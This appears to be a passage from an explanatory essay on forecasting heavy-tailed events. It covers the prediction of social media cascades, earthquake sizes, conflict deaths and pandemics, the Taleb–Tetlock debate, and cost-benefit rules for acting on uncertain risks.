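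They also looked again at single forecasts, using data from 2020. For temperature records, the ranking of AI and physics-based forecasts could reverse depending on which data set was treated as the truth. For wind records, ECMWF's physics-based forecast had smaller errors than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with either data set. That may reflect a real weakness in the AI models, but the averaging effect could also explain some of it, because the cases were selected for having broken a record.

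The new study refutes the claim that AI systems in general cannot forecast beyond local records, but it provides little evidence on the most extreme heat. Only 28 cases were more than two standard deviations beyond the record, and each case is one location at one time. A single heatwave can cover several neighbouring locations for days, so those 28 cases may come from only a few independent events.

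## What early observation adds once an event has begun

Forecasts improve sharply once a cascade has started, because some of the chance events that determine its size have already happened and the forecaster can see their result. In the Twitter data of Goel and colleagues, about one cascade in 100,000 reached 1,000 members, but about one in 25 of those that reached 100 members went on to reach 1,000.

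Early reshares also help the forecaster estimate the reproduction number, R. In the earlier example, half of all posts have R = 0.5 and half have R = 0.9. Suppose the forecaster cannot tell them apart beforehand. A post with R = 0.9 is about 14 times as likely to reach ten members as one with R = 0.5. Once a cascade has ten members, the chance that its R is 0.9 is therefore 93%, and its chance of reaching 100 members has risen from just under 1% to about 8.5%.

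The forecaster can also see whether a large account has joined in. *SEISMIC* (Zhao, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a 2011 tweet about the death of Muammar Gaddafi that also mentioned Justin Bieber. The carmaker Chevrolet's account retweeted it about half an hour after it went out, which may have kept it spreading. Hardly anyone could have predicted that retweet, but a forecaster could count Chevrolet's followers once it had happened.

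Finally, early counts show how much cumulative advantage has built up. In the Music Lab experiment, songs that got ahead attracted more listeners because they were ahead. A forecaster who sees a song's lead can use it to predict the song's eventual popularity without knowing whether quality or chance produced the lead.

### Will the cascade double?

Cheng and colleagues asked the doubling question described earlier at each number of reshares k. About half of the cascades that reach k grow past the median final size for that group, so guessing is right about 50% of the time. Under a power law, that median is 2^(1/a) × k, where a is the tail exponent. On Facebook, a was about 1.1, so the median was just under 2k.

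The dataset covers 150,572 public photos from June 2013 that had at least five reshares, each followed for 28 days. The table shows how well a simple statistical model predicted whether a photo's reshares would double, using different kinds of information available at the fifth reshare.

| Information | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Photo and caption | 56% | 0.58 |
| Original poster | 64% | 0.71 |
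| Shape of the cascade and its network | 67% | 0.74 |
| People who reshared | 73% | 0.80 |
| Timing | 78% | 0.87 |
| Everything | 80% | 0.88 |

Timing alone predicted growth almost as well as all the features combined. Photos that quickly reached five reshares tended to keep growing, as did those that needed fewer views to get there. Cascades whose first reshares came directly from the original post also doubled more often than those that had spread in a chain.

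Accuracy rose slightly as k, the number of reshares already observed, went from 5 to 100, even though the forecaster then had to predict further ahead, from 100 reshares to 200 instead of from 5 to 10. The photo and the original poster mattered less as k grew, while timing stayed about as informative.

Accuracy depended on who started the cascade. It was above 80% for pages, which belong to companies, celebrities and other public entities, and just under 70% for ordinary users. Pages started 81% of the cascades. Cheng and colleagues suggest that page cascades are easier to predict because a few large accounts do most of the spreading.

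They could also repeat part of the Music Lab's test without an experiment, because different people often upload the same photo. They found 983 groups of identical photos, picked ten cascades from each group and tried to predict, after five reshares, which would grow largest. Their best model was right 50% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The copies ended at very different sizes, as the songs did, but much of the difference was already visible at the fifth reshare.

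The doubling test gives little information about giant cascades because, as calculated earlier, only about one photo in 256 gets from five reshares to 1,280. If a forecaster flags the half of all photos that seem most likely to double, only about one flagged photo in 128 will become a giant, even if that half includes every future giant. The first few reshares were also less informative for larger cascades. Predicting which cascades of 1,000 to 2,000 reshares would finish in the upper half was considerably harder than doing the same for cascades of 100 to 200.

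### SEISMIC

Zhao and colleagues tried to forecast the final number of retweets itself. Their model, SEISMIC, is a self-exciting process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Seismologists use the same kind of process for aftershocks. In SEISMIC, every retweet shows the post to new followers, some of whom may retweet it in turn:

rate of new retweets at time t = p × Σ nᵢ φ(t − tᵢ)

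The sum covers the original poster and everyone who has retweeted so far. Person i has nᵢ followers and posted at time tᵢ. The function φ describes how long people take to react, and the infectiousness p is the chance that a follower who sees the post will retweet it.

To estimate φ, Zhao and colleagues used 15 tweets from accounts with huge followings, where nearly all retweets came directly from followers. The reaction rate was constant for five minutes and then fell as a power law. On the fitted curve, about 19% of reactions come in the first five minutes and 56% in the first hour, but the rest can take days.

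The basic estimate of infectiousness is

p = retweets so far / followers who have had time to react

The second quantity counts followers in proportion to the share of reactions expected by now under φ. Because posts go stale, the version in use covers only the second half of the time since posting and gives the most weight to the latest retweets.

If retweeters have n* followers on average, the reproduction number is R = p × n*, and the expected final count is

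retweets so far + p × (followers still to react) / (1 − R)

Dividing by 1 − R adds the retweets that later retweets will cause, as in the branching process. Suppose a post has 200 retweets and has appeared to 100,000 followers, of whom 80,000 have had time to react. Then p is 200/80,000, or 0.0025, and the other 20,000 followers are expected to add 50 retweets directly. If n* is 200, R is 0.5 and the forecast is 200 + 50/0.5, or 300 retweets. If a recent surge raised the estimate of p to 0.0045, R would be 0.9 and the forecast would rise to 200 + 90/0.1, or 1,100.

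Zhao and colleagues tested the model on tweets from October 2011, after setting its parameters on tweets from the week before. They scaled down the predicted growth by a factor chosen to minimise the median percentage error. The table shows how far forecasts were from the final count.

| Time since posting | Half of errors below | Three-quarters below | 95% below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 25% | 44% | 71% |
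| 1 hour | 15% | 30% | 62% |

The 15% error that the abstract gives for an "average" cascade is a median, and one tweet in 20 had an error of more than 62% after an hour. The model started forecasting only once a tweet had 50 retweets, so the ten-minute figures describe tweets that became popular very quickly. The final count also includes retweets that arrived before the forecast. If half had arrived by then, a 15% error in the final count is a 30% error in the number still to come.

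### When the forecast is infinite

If the estimated R is 1 or more, each retweet causes at least one more on average, so the formula gives no finite total. Real cascades stop because interest fades or the post runs out of new people to reach, but SEISMIC cannot predict when.

After 15 minutes, 1.8% of the tweets were above this critical point, and 1.3% were after an hour. The 100 most retweeted tweets made up only about 0.1% of the test set, so even these small shares could include all of them. The Gaddafi tweet, one of the five most retweeted, had no size forecast for its first 70 minutes.

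Yet SEISMIC put the same tweet on its list of likely hits after 30 minutes. Forecasters who can see that a post is spreading very quickly can rank it near the top without being able to predict its final size. Zhao and colleagues kept a list of the 500 tweets with the highest forecasts, and ten minutes after posting, the list included 78 of the eventual top 100.

### More recent evidence

Newer models still make large errors. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Multi-View Information Cascade Popularity Prediction*, compared 13 existing models with one of their own, which combines the cascade's early history with text, images and user profiles. They scored predictions only on growth after the observation period, using a logarithmic scale. Their model did best, but its typical error was a factor of about 2.2 on Twitter after one hour of observation and 3.2 on the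 Chinese platform Weibo after half an hour.

A simple neural network that used hand-made summaries of the early cascade had a typical error of 2.3 on Twitter, and the far more elaborate model improved on it only slightly. The gap was larger on Weibo, where the simple network's error was 3.9 and the elaborate model's was 3.2. Removing the images from the elaborate model made almost no difference on either platform.

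Observing for longer reduced the typical error on Weibo, to 2.8 after an hour. On Twitter, the error stayed at 2.2 when the observation period rose from one hour to three. Waiting longer gives the model more data but also changes the task, because the model no longer has to predict the early growth.

*From Veracity to Diffusion* (Savatteri, Vidal-Gorène and Cafiero, 2026) studies how tweets spread real and fake news. It adds up the likes on the first few tweets about each story and tests how well that sum identifies the stories with the most likes overall.

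| Stories | AUC after 1 tweet, top 5% | AUC after 10 tweets, top 5% | AUC after 1 tweet, top half | AUC after 10 tweets, top half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real news | 0.685 | 0.907 | 0.578 | 0.727 |
| Fake news | 0.661 | 0.537 | 0.574 | 0.665 |

Ten tweets contain at least as much information as the first one alone, so the fall to 0.537 means either that the sum of likes is a poor way to use that information or that there were too few top fake stories for a stable estimate. Real and fake stories are also hard to compare, because a real story needed about 59,000 likes to be in the top 5% and a fake one only about 2,800.

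The 0.907 for real news also warrants caution, because the likes on the first ten tweets are part of the total they are supposed to predict. A single hugely popular early tweet can therefore put a story in the top 5% by itself. The counts also appear to be the likes each tweet had when researchers collected the data, not when the tenth tweet went out. If so, someone watching the story live would have had less information.

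Gupta, Gorle and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Growth of Social Media Information Cascades*, avoid the first problem by predicting only what happens after the first 30 minutes. They aim to help fact-checkers decide which claims to look at first. They trained their model on 1,422 Twitter cascades and tested it on 352 others about different claims, so it could not benefit from having seen a test claim in training.

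The number of tweets in the first half hour gave an R² of 0.307 for the logarithm of later growth. Gupta and colleagues then added two measures of how the early activity was spread out. One is the entropy of the cascade's depth:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of tweets that are k steps from the original. If all 15 retweets come directly from the original, H is 0.34 bits. If they are spread evenly over three steps, it is 1.82. The other measure applies the same formula to six five-minute intervals.

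The two measures together raised R² to 0.323. Among the 97 cascades with at least 15 tweets in the first half hour, they raised it from 0.248 to 0.395, but the 95% confidence intervals for both improvements include zero. Across all cascades, the full model's predictions were still off by an average factor of about 3.3.

Gupta and colleagues propose using such forecasts to order a queue for human reviewers, who would check the claims. They warn that a low forecast should only move a claim down the queue, and does not show that the claim is safe to ignore. Early reactions also do not show reviewers which claims are false. In a separate data set, the stance and emotion of the first 15 replies distinguished true rumours from false ones with an AUC of only 0.54.

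### The cost of waiting

The average tweet in Zhao and colleagues' data received 75% of its retweets in the first six hours, so by the time a forecast is most accurate, there may be little spread left to encourage or prevent.

SEISMIC's list of 500 tweets included about 60 of the eventual top 100 after five minutes of observation, 78 after ten minutes, 82 after an hour and 93 after six hours. Most of the benefit came within the first ten minutes, and the next five hours and 50 minutes added only 15 of the top tweets.

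Suppose a platform could stop all further spread of the tweets on the list. Acting at five minutes, when about a quarter of the retweets had happened, would prevent about 45% of the top tweets' retweets (60% of the top tweets times the 75% of their retweets still to come). Acting at six hours would prevent only about 23% (93% times 25%). This rough comparison assumes that the top tweets are equal in size and spread at the same pace as an average tweet.

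Acting early also produces more false alarms. At five minutes, about 440 of the 500 tweets on the list would not end up in the top 100, compared with 407 at six hours. The difference hardly matters if a moderator only checks each tweet quickly, but even the later list contains far too many mistakes to be used for deletion.

Cheng and colleagues looked for a point after which further observation adds little to accuracy, and did not find one. Among photos that reached at least 100 reshares, accuracy rose linearly up to the hundredth reshare. But they measured observation in reshares rather than minutes. A fast cascade can go from five reshares to 100 quickly, so waiting for more reshares delays a forecast least when the post is spreading fastest.

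Forecasts become harder to check once a platform acts on them. Promoting a post because of a high forecast will increase its reshares, and suppressing it will reduce them. To measure the forecasts' accuracy, the platform would have to leave some of the flagged posts alone.

### Predicting success without explaining it

Martin and colleagues object that forecasts based on early results, such as a film's opening weekend, come too late to help anyone trying to create a success. Such forecasts amount to saying that "X will succeed tomorrow because it is successful today".

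Shulman, Sharma and Cosley (2016), in *Predictability of Popularity*, provide strong evidence for this objection. They applied Cheng and colleagues' test to songs on Last.fm, photos on Flickr, books on Goodreads and links on Twitter. Once five people had adopted an item (for example, by sharing it or marking it as a favourite), the full models predicted whether it would finish above the median with 73% to 83% accuracy. A model using only the time taken to reach five adoptions was about 97% as accurate on every site.

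The timing patterns were so general that a model trained on Flickr photos predicted the popularity of Twitter links as well as a model trained on Twitter did. But for 12 of the 25 other features, the direction of the relationship with popularity varied by site. Close connections among the first adopters, for instance, went with higher popularity on Flickr and lower popularity on Last.fm.

Shulman and colleagues then compared only items that had reached exactly five adoptions in the same time, such as 15 days for books. Without differences in speed, the models were poor at predicting which items would succeed, and their accuracy fell below 65% on all three sites with enough data.

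In Cheng and colleagues' test with copies of the same photo, timing was again the best predictor. The content could not explain why one copy started faster than another, but who uploaded it and when still could. So an author may not learn anything about quality from a forecast based on a fast start.

The objection matters less to someone who can make many attempts. A person who posts memes can publish 50 and promote the three that start fastest without learning why they did, but a film studio cannot do the same with films. Shulman and colleagues suggest that researchers who want to explain success should try to predict the speed of the first few adoptions, since most of the later difference in success comes from that speed.

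### Earthquakes that are still growing

A large earthquake can last several minutes, so seismologists also ask whether they can tell its final size from how it begins. In one theory, large earthquakes start differently from small ones. In the other, they all start alike, and conditions further along the fault determine when the rupture stops.

Münchmeyer, Leser and Tilmann (2022), in *A probabilistic view on rupture predictability*, trained neural networks to give a probability for every possible magnitude as an earthquake unfolded. The study used reconstructions of how fast ruptures released their energy, and recordings of about 38,000 earthquakes made at distant stations. Forecasts for earthquakes of different final sizes were almost the same until about halfway through the rupture. In the most detailed reconstructions, that point came after about 2 seconds for magnitudes of 6.5 to 7 and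 after 25 to 40 seconds for magnitudes of 8 to 8.5. Even then, the networks could not predict whether another patch of the fault would break.

*The deterministic behaviour of earthquake rupture beginning* (Longobardi, Colombelli and Zollo, 2025) used recordings from around the world and reached the opposite conclusion, finding that the ground's initial movement grew differently in small and large earthquakes. The two results may be compatible. Münchmeyer and colleagues note that high-frequency waves fade before they reach distant stations, so a signal in those waves might be visible only near the fault.

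An earlier claim that an earthquake's final size can be predicted early in its rupture did not hold up. Meier, Ampuero and colleagues (2020), in *Apparent earthquake rupture predictability*, traced it to a biased selection of earthquakes.

Laboratory earthquakes also give mixed evidence on whether early growth predicts final size. In *Under what circumstances is the final size of a laboratory earthquake predictable*, larger ruptures accelerated faster from the start because the fault held more stored energy. The pattern was weaker when a rupture ran past the point where an earlier one had stopped. For *Can Earthquake magnitude be predicted at rupture onset?*, Pardo, Corbi and colleagues (2026) produced thousands of small ruptures in a foam-rubber model of a fault. In their preliminary results, early growth accounted for less than 20% of the variance in final size.

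## Forecasting probabilities and deciding without a known size

People often have to prepare for a large event before it begins. An engineer designing a bridge doesn't know how large the next earthquake will be, but the design depends only on how likely the shaking is to exceed what the bridge can withstand. A forecaster can often estimate that probability even when a forecast of the earthquake's size would be useless.

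### What to forecast instead of a size

Instead of predicting a single size, a forecaster can list exceedance probabilities, which are the chances that an event will exceed each of several sizes. For example, the Gutenberg-Richter law, with the values that Berman and colleagues fitted for Southern California in 2026, gives the chance that an earthquake above magnitude 2.4 will reach any larger magnitude.

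| Magnitude | Chance that one earthquake reaches it | Expected number in the year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 57 | 17 | almost 100% |
| 5 | 1 in 720 | 1.4 | 75% |
| 6 | 1 in 9,000 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 7 | 1 in 113,000 | 0.009 | 0.9% |

The last column is 1 − e^(−expected number), which assumes that earthquakes occur independently. Real earthquakes cluster, so the true chance of at least one would be somewhat lower, and the chance of several would be higher. The US Geological Survey publishes its aftershock forecasts in a similar form. A repair crew might plan around the row for magnitude 5, while a dam owner would care more about the row for magnitude 7.

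Expected counts can also be useful on their own. VIEWS, a conflict forecasting system run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, forecasts 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine in 2026, 7,700 in Israel and Palestine, and 4,300 in Sudan (PRIO, 2025). The Ukraine forecast is less than half of the 59,600 deaths already recorded there in 2025, and the model accounts for the possibility that the war will end.

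An expected count may not be close to any likely outcome. If a war has a 45% chance of continuing and killing 60,000 people, and a 55% chance of ending early after 2,000 deaths, the expected death count is about 28,000. An aid agency that prepared for 28,000 deaths would prepare for far too many if the war ended early and too few if it continued.

Ranking countries by deadliness is easier than forecasting their death tolls. VIEWS correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. That could help an agency decide where to send staff, even if its forecast death tolls were wrong. But wars often last for years, so repeating the previous year's list might do nearly as well. PRIO doesn't report that comparison.

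### The VIEWS challenge

In 2023 the VIEWS team invited other researchers to forecast deaths in conflicts that involve a government. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules and the 24 models that 13 teams submitted. Some models covered countries worldwide, and others covered Africa and the Middle East in grid cells about 55 kilometres across. For each month, a team could submit up to 1,000 possible death counts, which together formed a probability distribution.

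The main forecasts were for July 2024 to June 2025 and used data only up to April 2024, so nobody could adjust a model to fit the outcomes. The teams also made forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using data up to the previous October.

The organisers asked for distributions because a single number does not show the risk of escalation. To adapt one of their examples, a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both give an expected count of 1.2, but would require very different preparations. A forecast of the most likely outcome would be even less informative. It would nearly always be "no deaths", because about 87% of monthly figures for countries and 99% of those for grid cells are zero.

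The organisers compared the entries with several simple benchmarks. One, Conflictology, treats a country's death counts from the past 12 months as 12 equally likely outcomes for each future month. If eight of those months had no deaths and the others had 3, 5, 12 and 90, the forecast is a one-in-three chance of any deaths and a one-in-12 chance of 90. In February 2025, PRIO reported that Conflictology was leading at both the country and the grid level, with two statistical models close behind it at the country level.

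### Why recent history is hard to beat

Conflictology does well because violence tends to persist. Its 12 past values reflect how often a place is peaceful, how bad a typical month of fighting is and how much the fighting varies. A more complex model has to estimate all this from data on income, population or politics, much of which changes too slowly to show when violence will start.

Earlier research found the same pattern. In the previous VIEWS competition, where entrants forecast changes in the number of deaths, most models did worse than a forecast of no change. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) found that the best predictor of international conflict was a model that used only the network of past conflicts. Adding other information usually made the predictions worse.

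If a country has had a peaceful year, Conflictology gives it no chance of deaths in the next one. A similar entry, by Drauz and Becker, "is by definition unable to predict any changes in trends", according to the 2024 preprint by Hegre and colleagues. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) makes the same criticism of machine-learning models that rely on past conflict, because they can rarely detect an escalation until it has begun to show in the data. But outbreaks are so rare that missing them barely worsens a forecast's average score over all places and months.

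The model in *Forests of UncertainT(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) beat the benchmarks. It first estimates the chance that a grid cell will have any deaths in a given month, then a distribution for the number of deaths if there are any. If the chance is 3%, about 30 of the forecast's 1,000 values come from that distribution and the rest are zeros.

The table gives scores on the CRPS, the main measure in the challenge, where lower is better. "With neighbours" is a version of Conflictology that also uses the past year's counts from surrounding cells.

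| Year | Always zero | Conflictology | With neighbours | Tree model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0.147 | 0.130 |
| 2019 | 0.115 | 0.118 | 0.107 | 0.101 |
| 2020 | 0.132 | 0.128 | 0.123 | 0.118 |
| 2021 | 0.940 | 0.930 | 0.928 | 0.925 |
| 2022 | 1.138 | 1.142 | 1.131 | 1.127 |
| 2023 | 0.224 | 0.524 | 0.250 | 0.215 |

The score for always forecasting zero equals the average number of deaths per cell per month, so the first column also shows how violent each year was. Deaths fell by about 80% from 2022 to 2023. Conflictology did badly in 2023 because its forecasts repeated counts from November 2021 to October 2022. A benchmark based on the last observed month alone scored far worse, at 9.75.

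The tree model beat the best benchmark every year, but the improvement ranged from about 10% in 2018 to 0.3% in 2022. In the two most violent years, a few very large death tolls that no model predicted account for most of the score.

Mittermaier and colleagues used simulations to interpret such small differences. Their best models beat the best benchmark by 0.007 on average. In a simulation without noise, correctly identifying three or four more of every 100 violent cell-months produced about the same gain. They conclude that the improvement is real rather than random. However, the simulation shows how large the improvement is but not whether chance could have produced it. The model beat the benchmark in all six years, which is better evidence that the improvement was not due to chance.

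In countries that had at least some deaths during the year, the model also ranked above every benchmark on average. It did worse in peaceful countries because it always assigns a small probability to violence, which slightly worsens its score each time none occurs. A forecast of exactly zero avoids that penalty but gives no warning of a first outbreak.

The challenge ended in 2025. Mittermaier and colleagues report that the tree models ranked first among all contributions at the grid level in the evaluation for July 2024 to June 2025. The ranking doesn't show whether the tree models overtook Conflictology, because Conflictology was a benchmark rather than a contribution. The tree models did not compete at the country level.

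Even the tree model predicts where violence will happen better than when. In one cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of the forecast values were zero, but a significant number of people died. A model with a good average score may therefore give little warning of such deaths, though a single case cannot show that the forecast was wrong, because outcomes with a 1% chance do happen.

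### How large the loss could be

The chance of passing a threshold can be fairly certain even when the likely loss beyond it is not. Under a power law, an event that has passed a threshold u exceeds a larger size x with probability (x/u)^(−a). This is the original power law with u as its minimum, so the average size of events above u is

u × a/(a − 1)

The average is 3.5u if a = 1.4 and 11u if a = 1.1. The table also gives the average when any loss above 100u counts as 100u.

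| a | Average size above u | Average with losses capped at 100u |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 2.7u | 2.6u |
| 1.4 | 3.5u | 3.1u |
| 1.2 | 6u | 4.0u |
| 1.1 | 11u | 4.7u |
| 1.0 | infinite | 5.6u |

Suppose 50 of the last 10,000 events exceeded u. The estimated chance of exceeding u is then 0.5%, with a standard error of only 0.07 percentage points. But if the same 50 events give an estimate of a = 1.4, its standard error is 0.2. The average loss is 2.7u if a is one standard error above the estimate, 6u if it is one below, and infinite if it is two below.

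This difference is central to a dispute between Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme risks, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) retells a story about a trader who says the market will probably rise but holds a position that gains if it falls. His boss is angry, but the trader's position is consistent with his forecast. If the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%, it will probably rise, but the average change is a fall of 2.3%.

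Taleb (2019) argues in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* that being good at yes-or-no forecasts does not lead to good results in practice, and may even be a bad sign. For example, an insurer could collect 1 a year to cover a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost 200. An insurer who forecasts "no disaster" every year will be right 99% of the time but lose an average of 1 a year.

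Under a bell curve, the distinction matters much less. Values more than four standard deviations above the average have a mean of only 4.2 standard deviations above it, so anyone who knows that a value will pass the threshold also knows roughly how large it will be.

Tetlock's best-known research uses tournaments in which people give probabilities for yes-or-no questions about world events. The most accurate participants are called "superforecasters". Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, call this a "masquerade" and argue that tournaments are the wrong way to estimate the tail of a distribution. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that tournaments were never meant to do that. They see no need to choose between better probability estimates and greater awareness of systemic risk.

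Yes-or-no forecasts can in fact provide an expected loss if they cover enough thresholds, because

average size = ∫ from 0 to ∞ of P(size > x) dx

If the questions stop at 100u, this calculation gives the capped averages in the table. The capped average is 89% of the full average at a = 1.4, but only 43% at a = 1.1, because most of the expected loss then comes from sizes beyond the last question. Taleb's objection is therefore strongest for the heaviest tails. It has little force if the loss is a fixed amount, as with a bond that pays out a set sum after a hurricane above a given strength.

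### The dispute over pandemic forecasts

Taleb and colleagues were replying to the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and two co-authors, who had argued in June 2020 that forecasting for COVID-19 had failed. *The system-wide effects of dispatch, response and operational performance* quotes their explanations for the failure, which included poor data, wrong assumptions, a lack of transparency, and "group-think and bandwagon effects". Ioannidis had warned in March 2020 that governments were making decisions without reliable data.

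Taleb and colleagues agree that the forecasts were poor but think both the forecasters and their critics misunderstood the problem. If the number of deaths has an extremely heavy tail, a single number describes the risk badly even if it turns out to be right. A wrong forecast therefore doesn't show that the danger was exaggerated.

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics and pandemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The average death toll was 4.9 million, but the median was 76,000. The estimated tail exponent was about 0.62, which would make the mean infinite if there were no limit on the number of deaths.

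The evidence for such a low exponent is weaker than Taleb and colleagues suggest. The estimate comes from only about 25 events with more than 200,000 deaths, and a range of two standard errors either way puts the exponent between roughly 0.4 and 1.7. Cirillo and Taleb changed the death tolls by up to 20% at random and still found an infinite mean, but this only tests whether the result holds up despite errors in the records, and doesn't address the small number of pandemics.

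Capping deaths at 7.7 billion, the world population in 2020, makes the mean finite. Cirillo and Taleb then estimate an average of 20.1 million deaths for events with more than 200,000 deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the data. The estimate depends heavily on the cap. A plain power law with a = 0.62 that runs from 200,000 to 7.7 billion has a mean of about 18 million. Halving the upper limit reduces the mean to about 14 million, although no recorded pandemic came close to either limit.

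Ioannidis and colleagues had also calculated that in 17 of 24 badly affected places, the average daily risk for someone under 65 was similar to that of driving between 13 and 101 miles. Taleb and colleagues object that an infection, unlike a death on the road, can start a chain of further deaths. This is a good objection to using the comparison to set public policy, but the comparison could still be accurate for one person in one season, after governments and the public had already taken precautions.

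Giving a range instead of a single number doesn't solve the problem either. Taleb and colleagues quote the statistician Andrew Gelman, who wrote that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard". Later evidence supports both claims. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of the models did worse than assuming case numbers would stay the same. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* examined 9.7 million forecasts of cases one to four weeks ahead. When cases were growing in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half the outcomes fell within the forecasters' 95% ranges.

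Ioannidis was right that the forecasts were unreliable, but that alone is not a reason to wait. Taleb and colleagues argue that early action is cheap and that the data people are waiting for often arrive too late, because the extreme outcomes come last. Whether to act early depends on the cost of acting and the loss it could prevent, and neither side calculated these in this exchange.

### When to act

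Suppose an event has a probability p and would cause a loss L. A precaution costs C and would avert part of the loss, B. The expected loss is p × L without the precaution and C + p × (L − B) with it. Acting is therefore better on average if

p × B > C, or p > C/B

For example, an aid agency can spend $2 million on moving supplies closer to a possible war zone, which would prevent $50 million of losses if war broke out. It should act if the chance of war is above 4%. If forecasters put the chance at 6%, 10% and 15%, their disagreement doesn't matter, because every estimate is above 4%. If they say 2% and 6%, the decision depends on who is right, and paying for a better forecast may be worthwhile.

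If B depends on the size of the event, the agency can check whether the decision would be the same for every plausible tail. For example, if the yearly chance of a loss above $100 million is 0.5%, the expected loss from such events is at least $0.5 million a year. It is $1.75 million if a = 1.4 and $5.5 million if a = 1.1. A precaution that prevented these losses for $300,000 a year would be worth buying however heavy the tail, while one that cost $3 million a year would be worth buying only if the tail was very heavy.

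Decisions about capacity depend even less on the average. Suppose each reserve hospital bed costs $1,000 a year and prevents a loss of $50,000 if a patient needs it. Another bed is worth adding as long as the yearly chance of needing it is above 2%. If the size of the year's largest surge follows a power law with a minimum of 100 patients, the best number of beds is

100 × 50^(1/a)

That is about 1,640 beds if a = 1.4 and 3,500 if a = 1.1. Even if a = 1, when the average surge is infinite, the hospital needs 5,000 beds. It has to know how likely a surge is to exceed its beds, but not how large the worst surge might be. Similarly, the Netherlands designs its dykes for extreme sea levels instead of the average, as Taleb and colleagues point out.

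PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) describes a fund that PRIO is working on with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization to build conflict forecasts into decisions of this kind. The fund would release money for food crises when an index passes a set level, but it had not launched by February 2026. PRIO says that the British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS, but that it rarely learns how the forecasts affect decisions. Forecasts may therefore improve without anyone being able to show that they have led to better responses.

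### Many small bets

When the largest outcomes are gains rather than losses, someone who can't predict which project will succeed can try many. If each of 50 independent projects has a 2% chance of becoming a great success, the chance of at least one success is 64%. With 150 projects, it is 95%. Each project can lose at most the money put into it, while a single success may pay for all the failures.

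Bakshy and colleagues applied this reasoning to marketing in their 2011 study of Twitter. They assumed a company paid each person a fixed amount plus a price per follower to post about its product. The most influential people were the best value if the fixed amount was high. Under a wide range of other assumptions, the company got more reshares for its money from people with average or below-average influence.

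Spreading money over many people doesn't necessarily make the total more predictable. In the earlier example of authors with 1,000 and a million followers, a thousand of the smaller authors would together have the same expected total and standard deviation as the larger author, because most of the randomness in both cases comes from followers deciding separately. The smaller authors would be safer if success also depended on something about each post that nobody could know beforehand, since a company that hired only the larger author would have just one post.

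Heavy tails weaken the benefit of making more bets, because averages settle slowly. If the variance is finite, reducing the typical error in an average tenfold takes 100 times as many bets. For a power law with a between 1 and 2, the error in an average of n independent results shrinks roughly in proportion to

n^(1/a − 1)

With a tail exponent of a = 1.4, reducing the typical gap between a portfolio's average return and the long-run average tenfold takes about 3,200 times as many bets. An investor with 100 startups may therefore do far better or worse than the long-run average. Most such investors would do worse, because that average includes a few very large successes, and a typical portfolio contains none of them.

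For losses with a below 1, pooling makes matters worse. The average loss grows with the pool, because a larger pool is more likely to include a catastrophe. At a = 0.62, a pool ten times as large would typically have an average loss about four times as high, until losses approached some physical limit. An insurer cannot make such a risk safe by selling more policies. The same is true if one event, such as a pandemic, would affect all its customers together.

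### Limiting the damage from one event

Capping the loss is another way to deal with an unknown tail. In the table of average losses, as a falls from 1.6 to 1.1, the average rises from 2.7u to 11u without a cap, but only from 2.6u to 4.7u with a cap of 100u. An insurer can so price a capped policy much more reliably than an uncapped one. The customer or the government bears any loss above the cap. A firm can do better by reducing how much it could lose, for example by not putting all its servers in one earthquake zone.

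Some precautions reduce the damage from events of every size. Building codes strengthen all new houses, so nobody has to predict which ones an earthquake will hit. For anything that spreads, the most valuable precaution is often to lower the reproduction number, R, which does not require identifying the dangerous cascade in advance. In the branching process, reducing R from 0.95 to 0.90 halves the average cascade size and makes the largest cascades far rarer.

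Taleb and colleagues recommend measures of this kind against pandemics: limiting events where one person can infect many others, quarantining travellers from distant places, and wearing masks. They regard lockdowns as a consequence of failing to take such measures early.

### Objections to precaution

Precautions cost money even when nothing would have happened. Suppose early border controls cost $2 billion per outbreak, one outbreak in 100 would become a pandemic without them, and they prevent half of those pandemics. Each pandemic prevented then costs $400 billion. That is worth paying to avoid a pandemic that would cost trillions of dollars, but not one that would cost $100 billion. Taleb and colleagues say prevention is orders of magnitude cheaper than cure, but they don't count the cost of acting on outbreaks that would have died out anyway.

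Taleb and colleagues reply more persuasively to critics who object to the economic damage from precautions. They point out that people change their behaviour when they can see a risk, whatever the government does. Restaurants in Sweden lost many customers in 2020 although the state did not impose a lockdown. A fair estimate of a precaution's cost should therefore leave out losses the disease would have caused anyway. But Taleb and colleagues also accept that lockdowns can do lasting harm and restrict personal freedom, so the calculation should include these effects too.

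A deeper problem with the rule p × B > C is that a large enough loss can justify almost any precaution. If a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, the rule supports spending up to $1 million to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of it. Nobody can estimate such a chance from data, and anyone who wants money for a project can claim that it prevents a catastrophe. If the expected loss is infinite, the rule supports paying any price for the smallest reduction in risk.

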